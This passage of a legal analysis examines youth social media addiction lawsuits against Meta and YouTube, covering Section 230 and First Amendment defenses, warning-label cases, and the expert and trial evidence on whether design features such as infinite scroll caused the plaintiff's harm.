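The justices also reviewed the decisions Meta had cited. They found that in nearly all of those that applied Section 230, the harm came from particular content, such as a defamatory review or terrorist propaganda. The exception was Judge Gonzalez Rogers's decision in the Oakland litigation, which they declined to follow because she did not appear to have considered the content element.

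Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, criticizes the Massachusetts court for returning to Section 230's plain language after more than a thousand decisions on the statute. He considers this a usual sign that judges are working toward a result they want. The criticism is somewhat unfair, because the justices discussed those decisions at length and took the content element from an earlier Fourth Circuit case, *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022). But several federal courts have said that a publisher's choices about how and to whom it distributes content are themselves protected, and the Massachusetts reading greatly weakens those statements.

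The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's ruling goes further than either California judge's. It lets Massachusetts argue that posts that vanish after 24 hours make children afraid of missing something, whereas Judge Kuhl and Judge Gonzalez Rogers both treated disappearing messages as a publishing decision. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts' Addiction Claims* (2026) reported on 6 May that a trial judge had applied the ruling to similar features of TikTok. In June, Meta asked the US Supreme Court for more time to seek review of the ruling.

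Four months later, the Ninth Circuit could have reviewed the Oakland rulings but did not decide the question. A party in federal court can normally appeal only when a case is over. Meta and TikTok had appealed early, from rulings on the claims of school districts and state attorneys general. They argued that Section 230 gave them a right not to face trial at all. If it did, an appeal after trial would come too late to protect that right.

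In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the argument that Section 230 grants immunity from suit and dismissed the appeals without ruling on the features. They pointed out that Congress knows how to grant such immunity in plain words and had not done so in Section 230. Meta relied on a clause stating that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law, but the judges read it as a rule about which law prevails. The Massachusetts justices had read the same clause as immunity from suit, which allowed them to hear Meta's early appeal, but they ruled against Meta on the features.

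Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reported that the cases could proceed. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's limits still apply, because the Ninth Circuit's dismissal also ended the plaintiffs' appeals against the parts of her rulings that they had lost. The Ninth Circuit noted that she had left some issues open, expressing "skepticism" about the warning claims but allowing them to continue "for now".

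### Infinite scroll under each test

The decisions use several tests, and they do not all give the same answer for infinite scroll.

| Test | Where it comes from | Result for infinite scroll |
|---|---|---|
| Would the company have to monitor other people's posts to meet its duty? | Ninth Circuit | No, because Instagram can pause a feed without reading a single post |
| Would fixing the feature change how the company publishes those posts? | Judge Gonzalez Rogers | Yes, in her view, so Section 230 bars the claim |
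| Does the claim seek to impose liability for what the posts say? | Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court | No, if the endless feed is harmful whatever it contains |
| Must the plaintiff show that an algorithm favors one type of content? | *M.P.* | No, because a feed can be endless even if posts appear in order of time |
| Is the information the platform's own speech? | *Anderson* | Probably yes for recommended posts, but unclear for the scrolling itself |
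| Did the platform help make the content unlawful? | *Roommates.com* and *Dyroff* | The test fits poorly, because the plaintiff need not identify any unlawful post |

The monitoring test is the simplest to apply, but it can't settle the question alone. The Ninth Circuit described it as a reason to bar a claim, and did not hold that every claim that passes the test must go to trial. The parties in the Breathitt case showed that some of the court's other decisions point in different directions. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the court said that a claim does not fail merely because it stems from third-party content. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), it rejected design claims because the features were not independent of Grindr's role in publishing what its users wrote.

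Infinite scroll falls between those two decisions. A platform can pause a feed without monitoring, which favors K.G.M. But deciding how many posts to deliver at once looks more like a publisher's choice than supplying a speed filter does. The claim is therefore strongest when the proposed remedy leaves every post available and changes only what the user must do to see the next one.

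## How the court answered the First Amendment defense

Judge Kuhl ruled that Section 230 does not cover notifications and like counts because the companies design them. Meta can use the same reasoning to argue that Instagram's notifications are its own speech and that the First Amendment therefore protects them.

The defense is available against a private plaintiff like K.G.M. because a court uses state power when it awards damages. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court overturned a libel award that an Alabama city official had won against the newspaper. A publisher that expects to lose lawsuits will print less, just as it would if it expected fines.

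The First Amendment defense covers the company's own expression, which Section 230 does not, and Congress cannot repeal it. But Section 230 bars every claim it covers, while a restriction on speech can survive a First Amendment challenge if the government has a good enough reason for it. A restriction based on the content of speech must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. A restriction unrelated to content, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the restriction and that interest.

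### The companies' strongest argument

Meta told the Los Angeles Superior Court in 2025 that K.G.M.'s claims would force it to change how it "curates and organizes content". It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a decision about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, had challenged both laws. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because NetChoice had not shown how the laws would affect the full range of services they covered. But the majority explained that a platform makes editorial choices when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does, and that the First Amendment protects those choices.

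*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) helps the companies answer the objection that their apps are too absorbing to count as ordinary speech. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors and argued that games were different because the player takes part in the violence. The Supreme Court replied that good literature also draws readers in, and it struck down the ban. NetChoice (2024) quoted *Brown* in a complaint against a California social media law for the principle that minors have substantial free speech rights.

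Together, the two decisions support a strong argument against holding platforms liable for features that keep people scrolling or watching. A novelist might end every chapter on a cliffhanger to keep people reading late, and a television network might start the next program immediately to keep them watching. Few people would let a jury award damages against either for doing so. Infinite scroll and autoplay arguably keep people looking at posts and videos in the same way.

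K.G.M. can argue that both decisions differ from her case. The law in *Brown* singled out games for their violent content, while she did not object to any particular subject. The laws in *Moody* affected which posts a platform carried, not whether a feed ever stops. The *Moody* majority also left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". Judges disagree about how much weight to give that reservation, and Goldman has criticized one judge for using a hedged line in *Moody* to reach a conclusion that conflicts with the rest of the opinion.

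### The October 2023 ruling, step by step

Judge Kuhl first rejected the First Amendment defense before the Supreme Court decided *Moody*. The companies had compared themselves to distributors of harmful songs and films. One of their main precedents was *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a suit over a song with lyrics about suicide. Judge Kuhl replied that a song is obviously expression, so the court in *McCollum* only had to decide whether the lyrics fell within the exception for speech that incites lawless action. She faced the more basic question of whether features such as endless scroll are expression at all.

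The judge began with the rule that the First Amendment does not protect conduct merely because it involves speech. An employer can be liable for discrimination carried out through spoken words, and a radio station can be liable for a dangerous contest it announces on air. Conduct also does not become protected speech just because someone intends it to express an idea.

Judge Kuhl then returned to *Winter*, the mushroom book case, in which the Ninth Circuit had used a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets as its example. She compared the platforms' design features to the physical volume and the users' posts to the sonnets. The comparison fits a scrolling mechanism, which handles every post the same way. It fits notifications and like counts less well, because the company may have written the words in a notification, and a like count is also a statement from the company to the user.

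Judge Kuhl next considered *Bill v. Superior Court* (1982), in which a woman who was shot outside a cinema showing a violent movie sued the filmmakers. In the judge's reading, the woman lost because the movie's content had attracted the violent people to the cinema. The children in the social media cases, however, had each seen different posts, and they alleged that the platforms' features harmed them regardless of what they saw.

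Judge Kuhl accepted that the First Amendment would bar a claim that the companies had directed children to harmful content, which was essentially the claim that had failed against Netflix. In her court, the First Amendment therefore barred some of the same claims about recommendations as Section 230 did.

She also wrote that the companies had failed to explain how changing their features would discourage other people's speech. Critics of the verdict have since offered explanations. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* argues that liability for recommendations would lead companies to recommend less and remove more borderline material. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* (2026) that platforms might take "a broad axe" to posts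 about mental health, including posts on suicide prevention. These fears are reasonable about a rule that covers content, but less persuasive about K.G.M.'s case, because the jury instruction excluded recommendations and removing posts would not make an endless feed stop.

Judge Kuhl then turned to the argument that endless scroll resembles a publisher's decision about how to compile information. She agreed that the First Amendment generally protects publishers when they organize information, and that a court cannot make a newspaper print a politician's reply to its editorials. But the companies had cited no case in which a plaintiff sued a publisher over how it supplied information rather than over the information itself. She also distinguished an appeals court decision against Florida's law, one of the two that later reached the Supreme Court in *Moody*, because Florida had tried to control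 political content. The lack of a precedent could also favor the companies, though. Perhaps nobody had sued a publisher on this theory because everyone assumed such a suit would fail.

Judge Kuhl's most unusual argument relied on *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), a case about unwanted speech in the home. The Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from mailing them material they considered sexually provocative, reasoning that the sender's rights ended at the boundary of the recipient's home. Judge Kuhl reasoned that addicted children could not avoid the videos and notifications that reached them day and night, so the companies' right to send them had a similar limit. She accepted that the companies might deliver less content as a result.

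*Rowan* is a better precedent for notifications than for feeds. The householder in *Rowan* had asked the sender to stop sending mail, whereas a girl who opens Instagram has asked to see posts. Judge Kuhl could treat the two situations as alike only by assuming, as she had to on a demurrer, that the girl was addicted and no longer had a real choice. A notification at 2 a.m. is more like unwanted mail because it arrives whether or not she has opened the app.

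Judge Kuhl ended with a brief citation to *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), in which the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of concerts at a Central Park bandshell. The city did not restrict what the musicians played. *Ward* may be the most useful precedent for K.G.M., because its reasoning applies even if infinite scroll is expression. A court could treat liability for infinite scroll as a limit on how a company delivers posts and ask whether protecting children justifies that limit.

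### The answer after *Moody*

In January 2025, Judge Kuhl again held, despite *Moody*, that the allegedly addictive features are unlike a publisher's choices about a compilation. She repeated this in November when she denied Meta summary judgment. She added that K.G.M. had evidence of harm from the features themselves, so a jury had to decide what had caused her injuries.

In late October 2025 the judge rejected requests by other young plaintiffs to strike the defense, so the companies could argue free speech protection to jurors, as Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025) reported. But the verdict forms in K.G.M.'s case contained no question about the First Amendment. The jurors decided that the companies' negligence had harmed K.G.M., which does not settle whether a feature is speech.

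Judge Kuhl has consistently answered, including after the trial, that the features harmed K.G.M. regardless of what she viewed, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. That is a good reason to think the verdict did not punish the companies for the message of any post, but it doesn't prove that the verdict didn't restrict expression. A city that limits the volume at a concert, for example, has to justify the limit even if it ignores the lyrics, because the concert is still speech.

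### Like counts and private accounts in the Ninth Circuit

A challenge to a California statute is the best test of Judge Kuhl's reasoning. The Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, restricts several of the features K.G.M. blamed unless a parent agrees. NetChoice sued to block it. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (September 2025), Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel that most of the challenged provisions could stand for the time being, but not a rule about likes.

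California's rule required platforms to hide by default the number of likes, shares and other reactions to posts in a minor's personalized feed. Judge Nelson held that the rule depended on the content of speech. Instagram could show a minor a photograph, and could presumably say that other people had reacted to it, but could not say how many had liked it. The rule therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. It probably failed, because California could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters for like counts, or taught parents and children about them.

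The panel treated the Act's private-account requirement differently. A minor's account must start in a private mode, in which only people connected to the minor can see or respond to the minor's posts. The panel applied intermediate scrutiny because the requirement affects who can communicate with a child but not what they can say. The requirement passed because children in private mode cannot shape their habits to win the approval of a worldwide audience, which should reduce the time they spend on the app.

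Judge Nelson was more cautious about personalized feeds. He said an algorithm is more likely to be expressive if it carries out human editors' instructions, and probably is not if it merely gives users what their behavior suggests they want. To decide where Instagram or YouTube falls between those two kinds, a court would need evidence about how each one works, and NetChoice had not provided enough. The panel therefore let the restrictions on feeds stand without deciding whether either company's feed is speech.

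The trial judge in the same case, Edward Davila, had already blocked the Act's limits on notifications at night and during school hours. The *Harvard Law Review*'s case comment *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* explains that he applied intermediate scrutiny and found the limits too narrow because they covered social media companies but left other websites free to send notifications. California did not appeal that part of his decision.

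| Feature | K.G.M.'s trial | Litigation over the California Act |
|---|---|---|
| Like counts | Jurors could consider them | Hiding them by default probably fails strict scrutiny |
| Notifications | Jurors could consider them | The trial judge blocked limits on their timing under intermediate scrutiny |
| Private accounts | Section 230 barred liability for public profiles by default | A private default passes intermediate scrutiny |
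| Personalized feeds | Jurors could not hold the companies liable for recommending third-party content | The limits survived because NetChoice lacked evidence about how the feeds work |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Jurors could consider them | The challenged provisions did not address them directly |

The Ninth Circuit's decision only partly helps K.G.M. It rejected a rule about likes, a feature that could have supported liability in her trial. The rule it upheld was about account privacy, which could not have supported liability, but the ruling still helps her by analogy. Like a private account, a feed that pauses leaves every message available and changes only how people reach it. But even the privacy rule had to pass intermediate scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with Judge Kuhl's view that a claim avoids the First Amendment if the harm doesn't depend on content.

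Judge Davila's decision on notifications weakens her case less than it first appears, because he objected that the Act singled out social media. Negligence law applies to any business that carelessly injures someone, so a news website whose notifications woke children all night could in principle face the same claim.

### What this means for a verdict based on likes

Suppose Instagram shows a 13-year-old that her photograph has four likes and her friend's has 200. She is miserable because she learns from the number that she is less popular. A jury that awards her damages for this would be penalizing Instagram for telling her something true. The award would do much of what California probably cannot do by statute. The general wording of negligence law would not fully solve this problem, because the careless act would still be displaying a particular fact.

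Now suppose Instagram holds back some likes and releases them in bursts to bring the girl back to the app. The Master Complaint alleged that the platforms used rewards this way. She could object to the timing, and her objection would be the same whether the bursts brought four likes or 200. That claim looks more like the volume limit in *Ward*, and K.G.M. would have a better chance of defending it on appeal.

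Lanier's closing argument for K.G.M. touched on both theories. The lost sleep he described relates mainly to timing and frequency, while her anxiety about her friendships may relate more to what she inferred from the likes. Judge Kuhl did not rule on likes separately before the trial, and the verdict forms did not mention them, so an appeals court that thought the First Amendment protected like counts would not know whether any juror had relied on them.

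*Bonta* is not conclusive, however, because California courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit and the panel decided only that NetChoice was likely to win. The *Harvard Law Review* comment criticizes the reasoning on likes as cursory and says the panel relied on a precedent about a different kind of law, which made companies report on risks to children. That precedent had suggested voluntary filters as an alternative, and a default that parents can switch off is not very different. The comment's main objection is that the panel blocked the rule for every website without examining how it would affect each one. It accepts that the panel may have been right about NetChoice's own members, which include Meta and Google.

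### Whether a duty to warn compels speech

The failure-to-warn claim raises a different constitutional problem, because it penalizes the companies for what they did not say. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In the classic case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that public schools could not make children salute the flag.

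Governments often require warnings on products such as medicines and ladders. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, courts apply a lenient test when the government makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. Several lawsuits now concern whether warnings about social media qualify for that test.

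Colorado passed a law requiring platforms to warn users under 18 about social media's effects on their health. The warning was to appear after an hour's use in a day, or when a minor was online between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), Judge William Martinez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the law on 6 November 2025, one day after Judge Kuhl sent K.G.M.'s case to trial. Goldman (2025) explains in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* that the judge applied strict scrutiny and the law failed.

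Judge Martinez refused to use the lenient test for two main reasons, according to AEI's *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech*. The warnings were not commercial speech, because they didn't advertise anything or propose a sale. They were also not purely factual and uncontroversial, because people still argue about how social media affects children.

Colorado appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Forty-three states and the District of Columbia supported it, arguing that the law could pass even strict scrutiny (Curley, *States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law*, 2026). NetChoice compared the warnings to labels that a government might force onto films, book jackets and songs (MLex, *NetChoice says Colorado should deliver own message on social media risks*, 2026). The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also opposed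 the law (MediaPost, *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law*, 2026). Colorado replied in a brief that it was asking companies only for "factual, research-based information" about their own products (quoted in MediaPost, *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026).

The Tenth Circuit will not settle that disagreement in this case. Colorado dropped its appeal on 2 December 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), an announcement by WLF, a legal advocacy group that had filed a brief against the law. The trial judge's order remains in force, but it does not bind courts elsewhere.

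Minnesota's law goes further, because it requires mental health warnings for users of all ages. NetChoice challenged it on 29 April 2026 (Grande, 2026, *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate*). In its complaint, NetChoice (2026) relies on *Barnette* and the Colorado decision. It has since argued that the law would turn companies into "mouthpieces" for the state, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*.

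Meta and YouTube can make a similar argument about K.G.M.'s verdict. They deny that their platforms are addictive, and the risk of paying damages pressures a company to describe its service as dangerous even if it doesn't believe that. The danger can still be controversial after a jury finds that it exists.

But K.G.M.'s claim differs from the state laws in ways that favor her. Colorado and Minnesota required a warning on every covered platform, whether or not anyone had proved it dangerous, while K.G.M. had to prove that these two platforms were dangerous enough to need one. Nobody dictated the wording either, so Meta could have written its own warning, or avoided the need for one by making the feature safe.

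Scharf reported that when Judge Kuhl allowed the warning claims in January 2025, she also rejected a First Amendment challenge to them, but only for liability based on an app's own features. That limit brings the claim closer to one over an ordinary product warning, but the contents of the warning would still matter a great deal. Saying that Instagram sends notifications at night that can wake a child is close to stating a plain fact about the service, while saying that social media causes depression would mean taking a side in the debate that troubled Judge Martinez. On this claim, the jurors were asked only whether each company had failed to give an adequate warning, so the verdict form does not show which kind they had in mind.

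## The evidence that design features caused the harm

K.G.M. still had to prove that features such as infinite scroll had harmed her regardless of what she was watching. Judge Kuhl's rulings on Section 230 and the First Amendment both depended on this. The features needed only to be a substantial factor in the harm, alongside any others, but under California law conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

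K.G.M. needed evidence of both general causation, meaning that something can cause a certain harm, and specific causation, meaning that it harmed this particular plaintiff. A smoker with lung cancer, for example, no longer has trouble showing that cigarettes can cause the disease, but he may still have to show that they contributed to his own tumor.

### The ruling on expert witnesses

Before the trial, the companies asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all 11 of the plaintiffs' experts on general causation. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), California judges must exclude expert opinions that are speculative or lack a reasonable basis, but may not choose between competing experts.

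In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's ruling of 22 September 2025, Judge Kuhl compared two appeals court decisions. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), a son blamed his father's lymphoma on diesel exhaust at work. The trial judge excluded his experts because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that cancer. The appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may reach a conclusion that no published study has reached. The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which an expert blamed a diabetes drug for heart failure based on one study. He admitted that its result could have been due to chance, and he had ignored other studies that found no link. The social media experts had mostly reviewed a large body of research, so Judge Kuhl thought their evidence was closer to the evidence in *Garner*.

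The companies mainly objected that the experts could not separate the effects of features from those of content. Judge Kuhl replied that an expert on general causation only has to explain that features can cause harm, and may accept that content can too. She said jurors often sort out mixed causes, as when an employee becomes depressed after a wrongful dismissal while also going through a divorce. She conceded that separating content from design "may not be an easy task".

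Defense lawyers asked Kara Bagot, a child and adolescent psychiatrist, whether she knew of any study in which two groups saw the same posts but had different features. She couldn't name one offhand, "mainly because the content is sort of intertwined with the features". But Judge Kuhl said that Bagot had relied on studies that found harm regardless of content, which suggested that features common to all the platforms were responsible.

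Studies that don't record what people watched are weak evidence that design features caused the harm, because they can't rule out that the videos themselves did. Judge Kuhl could still admit the evidence because she was deciding whether the experts' methods were reliable, not whether their conclusions were right.

Anna Lembke, an addiction psychiatrist at Stanford, had a better explanation of how content and design work together, in which design features prolong the sessions that content starts. She said that a certain type of video may draw people to YouTube, but "very quickly the medium will overtake the significance of the content", and they end up watching videos they never planned to see.

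The companies also attacked the quality of the research. Many of the studies measured social media use and mental health at the same time, so they could not show which came first. Dimitri Christakis, a pediatrician, cited a survey of American high school students in which frequent users had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness, but he acknowledged that sadness might lead teenagers to social media instead. Judge Kuhl left this objection for cross-examination, since the experts had also considered experiments and studies that followed the same people over time. Several experts had applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation reflects a cause. The criteria include the strength of the link, its consistency across studies, and whether the supposed cause came first.

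Some of the experts had been more cautious outside court. Eva Telzer, a neuroscientist at the University of North Carolina, had co-written a 2025 paper calling the associations between adolescents' social media use and their well-being "inconclusive". Christakis had written in a 2019 editorial that "content drives any observed effects". Judge Kuhl thought that the companies could raise such statements at trial, but that the statements did not make the experts' methods unreliable.

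The companies also cited a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health "at the population level". This weakens K.G.M.'s case less than it seems to, because a feature could seriously harm a small group of vulnerable children while barely changing the national average. She only had to prove that she was one of those children.

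Judge Kuhl excluded all testimony from one witness, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves. Rubaek had no reliable method for showing that design features cause self-harm. The judge also stopped experts from telling jurors what the companies had known or intended. She allowed Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at Facebook, to explain how features encourage excessive use, but not to give an expert opinion that they cause depression.

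Bagot had accepted that people sometimes use YouTube in ways that are not social media. Judge Kuhl wrote that a plaintiff would therefore have to show that her harm came from YouTube's social media features, "rather than from watching videos on YouTube".

### The ruling on K.G.M.'s own evidence

All four companies then asked for summary judgment in K.G.M.'s case. She needed only enough evidence to create a factual dispute, and Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court found in an order of 5 November 2025 that K.G.M. had provided it.

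Meta argued again that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content, but she had testified before trial that the feature itself harmed her, and Meta had not objected to that testimony. Her testimony against YouTube was that autoplay contributed to her addiction and that social media contributed to her anxiety and depression. Bagot's report supplied the general link between autoplay and addiction.

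Meta also pointed out that K.G.M. had used Instagram instead of Facebook because she liked the content there. Judge Kuhl accepted that this might explain why she started, but said other evidence suggested that the features had affected her continued use. ByteDance, then still a defendant, argued that her problems began before she joined TikTok. The judge answered that a jury could decide whether TikTok had made those problems worse.

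K.G.M.'s own belief that autoplay had addicted her was enough to reach a jury, but it is limited evidence on a medical question. She could describe how long she watched and how she felt, but she could not observe whether autoplay had worsened an illness. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025), a defense lawyer warned Judge Kuhl at an October hearing that letting non-experts testify about medical causation would be "reversible error", a mistake that can overturn a judgment. Judge Kuhl wondered how she could distinguish distressed people who had seen a doctor from those who had not. In September she had noted that California juries may award damages for emotional distress without expert testimony. That rule suits a claim about feeling anxious better than one about a diagnosed condition such as body dysmorphia.

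### K.G.M.'s testimony

K.G.M. first testified on 26 February 2026. *20-year-old claiming social media addiction in landmark trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) and *Plaintiff testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* (Courthouse News) reported what she said about each feature. The table's last column gives an explanation that would not make the companies liable.

| Feature | What she described | Another explanation |
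|---|---|---|
| Notifications | They gave her a "rush", and she went to the bathroom during school to check them | She wanted to know what her friends had posted |
| Likes | She created nine extra YouTube accounts to like and comment on her own videos, and felt "stupid, or silly" when she got few likes | She wanted approval, and the likes came from other users |
| Continuous video | She always wanted to see the next video, and once spent 16 hours on Instagram in a day | She found the videos interesting |
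| Appearance filters | She used them on "almost all" of the Instagram photos that her lawyers displayed, and cried when she saw unfiltered pictures of herself | She already disliked her looks, partly because of remarks at home |

Her most useful evidence was about losing control. She said she had tried and failed to limit her YouTube use, and that she felt panic when her mother took her phone away. Other users bullied her on YouTube, but she said she stayed because being off it "bothered me more". Although the jurors could not hold YouTube liable for the bullying, they could treat her inability to leave as a sign of compulsion.

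This testimony fits the criteria for addiction that Lembke had summarized for the court as the "4 Cs": loss of control, compulsion, craving, and continued use despite the consequences. It cannot show how much each feature contributed, because K.G.M. used them all together.

The timing of her problems was also hard to establish. K.G.M. said she had not had the negative feelings associated with her body dysmorphia before she began using social media and filters. But she started using YouTube at 6, so jurors had very little earlier history for comparison.

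Meta's lawyer Phyllis Jones did the most damage to K.G.M.'s testimony on cross-examination, when she directed her nearly 20 times to the transcript of her 2025 deposition, the sworn questioning before trial. K.G.M. testified at trial that particular events in her family had not affected her mental health, or had not contributed much to her anxiety and depression, but in the deposition she had often said the opposite. She explained that she "may have misspoke at times". The inconsistencies concerned the central question in Meta's defense, so a skeptical juror had good reason to doubt her account of what caused her illness, but less reason to doubt how much she had used the apps.

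### Psychiatrists and a therapist

Lembke testified early in the trial that behavioral addictions mirror drug addiction. She named autoplay as one of the addictive features of YouTube and Instagram, as Swift (2026) reported in *YouTube opens trial defense in LA as Stanford psychiatrist flags addictive design*.

In her pre-trial report, Lembke explained the mechanism of addiction. A rewarding behavior temporarily increases the activity of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. If the person repeats the behavior often enough, the brain adapts by producing less dopamine and becoming less sensitive to it. Pleasure then becomes harder to feel, and the person returns to the behavior mainly to escape the discomfort of stopping. Lembke had no study that measured dopamine release while people used social media. She reasoned by analogy from other addictions and said that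 psychiatrists diagnose addiction from patterns of behavior, not from brain scans. Her evidence could persuade jurors that autoplay can hook a child, but it could not show what had happened to K.G.M.

Bagot testified for four days about social media's addictive effects, according to *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). On the last of those days, a UCLA psychiatrist told the jury that K.G.M.'s addiction had contributed to friction with her mother, according to *Social Media Addiction Fed Girl's Conflict With Mom, Jury Told* (Clough, 2026).

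K.G.M. said that most of her arguments with her mother were about her phone, which partly answers the companies' claim about her family. If so, some of the conflict resulted from her social media use and was not a separate cause of her illness. But her father had left the home when she was 3, and she agreed that her mother had hit her a few times when she did not understand her math homework.

Victoria Burke, a therapist, treated K.G.M. for about six months in 2019, long before the trial. She testified that social media was a contributing factor in K.G.M.'s problems, according to the Reuters story in Interaksyon, *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist’s testimony*. Huamani and Ortutay reported that Burke said events on the platforms could "make or break" K.G.M.'s mood.

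Meta's lawyer questioned Burke about her notes for roughly three hours. The notes contained much about bullying in person, stress at school and trouble at home. Most of their references to social media recorded that K.G.M. felt she had a place to be seen there, unlike at home or at school. Burke's evidence supported a link between social media and K.G.M.'s moods, but it did not connect her moods to autoplay, notifications or any other feature. If something on Instagram ruined her day, it could easily have been a cruel comment rather than a feature of the app.

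### Documents and executives

Courthouse News reported that Lanier introduced many internal documents that appeared to show Meta employees knew their products were addictive. Judge Kuhl had let the experts explain how company research supported their opinions. Such documents are direct evidence of carelessness but only indirect evidence of causation. If a company's own researchers conclude that a feature keeps teenagers online against their wishes, jurors have a reason to believe it does. However, the researchers had never studied K.G.M.

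The evidence on filters was the most specific. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that experts Meta consulted said appearance-enhancing filters contributed to body-image problems among young girls. Zuckerberg kept the filters and called removing them "paternalistic". He told the jury that Meta had balanced safety and self-expression by allowing the filters but not recommending them. K.G.M.'s lawyer also pressed Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about keeping filters that researchers had flagged as harmful to teenagers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Instagram Boss Grilled in Trial on Teen Use* (2026).

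The evidence linking filters to harm was unusually complete. Instagram supplied the filters, experts warned Meta about a particular harm, K.G.M. used the filters constantly, and she was later diagnosed with body dysmorphia. Meta could still argue that she used them because she already disliked her appearance. Zuckerberg's answer was a reasonable defense of filters for adults, but Meta's decision not to recommend them would have done little for a girl whose friends told one another to "put a filter on it".

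The executives resisted the broader claim about addiction. Zuckerberg denied that Meta's goal had always been to increase the time people spent on its apps. Mosseri testified that he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to social media, according to PBS News' *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted* (2026). Neither is a psychiatrist, so their testimony about addiction was better evidence of Meta's attitude than of whether people can be clinically addicted to social media.

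Béjar told Scientific American, for *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, that the company built infinite scroll and autoplay to increase time spent, and chose notifications for "the rate at which they bring people back into the app". He also recalled that Instagram once told users "you're all caught up" when they had seen all the new posts. Instagram later put suggested posts below that message so that people could keep scrolling. His example shows that a stopping point was feasible. It also supports the inference that these features lengthen sessions, since the company would otherwise have little reason to keep them, though whether longer sessions make children ill is a separate question.

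### The companies' explanation of her illness

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s circumstances would have been the same if she had never used Instagram, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History*. This was Meta's best argument because it directly addressed the legal test.

There was plenty of evidence for other causes of K.G.M.'s harm. She agreed under cross-examination that her mother had been physically and emotionally abusive around sixth grade, when K.G.M. was harming herself. When K.G.M. was 13, her older sister attempted suicide, and K.G.M. had to call the police. Her sister also had an eating disorder. K.G.M. admitted that her father's sexual and demeaning remarks about women had affected how she saw herself. The companies also pointed to bullying at school, a learning disability, and her use of TikTok and Snapchat.

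Two people who had treated K.G.M. gave the defense some support. A psychiatrist testified by deposition that her struggles came primarily from "significant" family conflict, according to Daily Journal's *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict* (2026). *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff's Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that a former therapist blamed a volatile mix of circumstances and not social media alone. The psychiatrist's opinion helped Meta more, because a mix that includes social media is close to what K.G.M. had to prove. But even if family conflict was the primary cause, social media could still have been a substantial one.

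Meta told reporters that "not one of her therapists identified social media as the cause" of her illness. That may well be true, but Burke had called social media a contributing factor.

Krishna, a psychiatrist and defense expert, interviewed K.G.M. for three hours and reviewed more than 200 medical records going back to early childhood. California Insider's *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles* reported her conclusion that K.G.M.'s anxiety began before she used social media. If she was right, the platforms did not cause the anxiety to begin, but they could still have made it worse. K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that her difficult childhood made her an especially vulnerable user. Both sides thus relied on much of the same family history, and the jurors had to decide whether it explained her illness without the platforms or made her more susceptible to harm from them.

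#### The missing diagnosis

No doctor or therapist had diagnosed K.G.M. with a social media addiction or treated her for one. She said she never raised the subject because she thought they would tell her to give up the apps, and she did not want to. Her explanation is believable, since people with addictions often hide them, but it means that no medical record from the time confirms her account.

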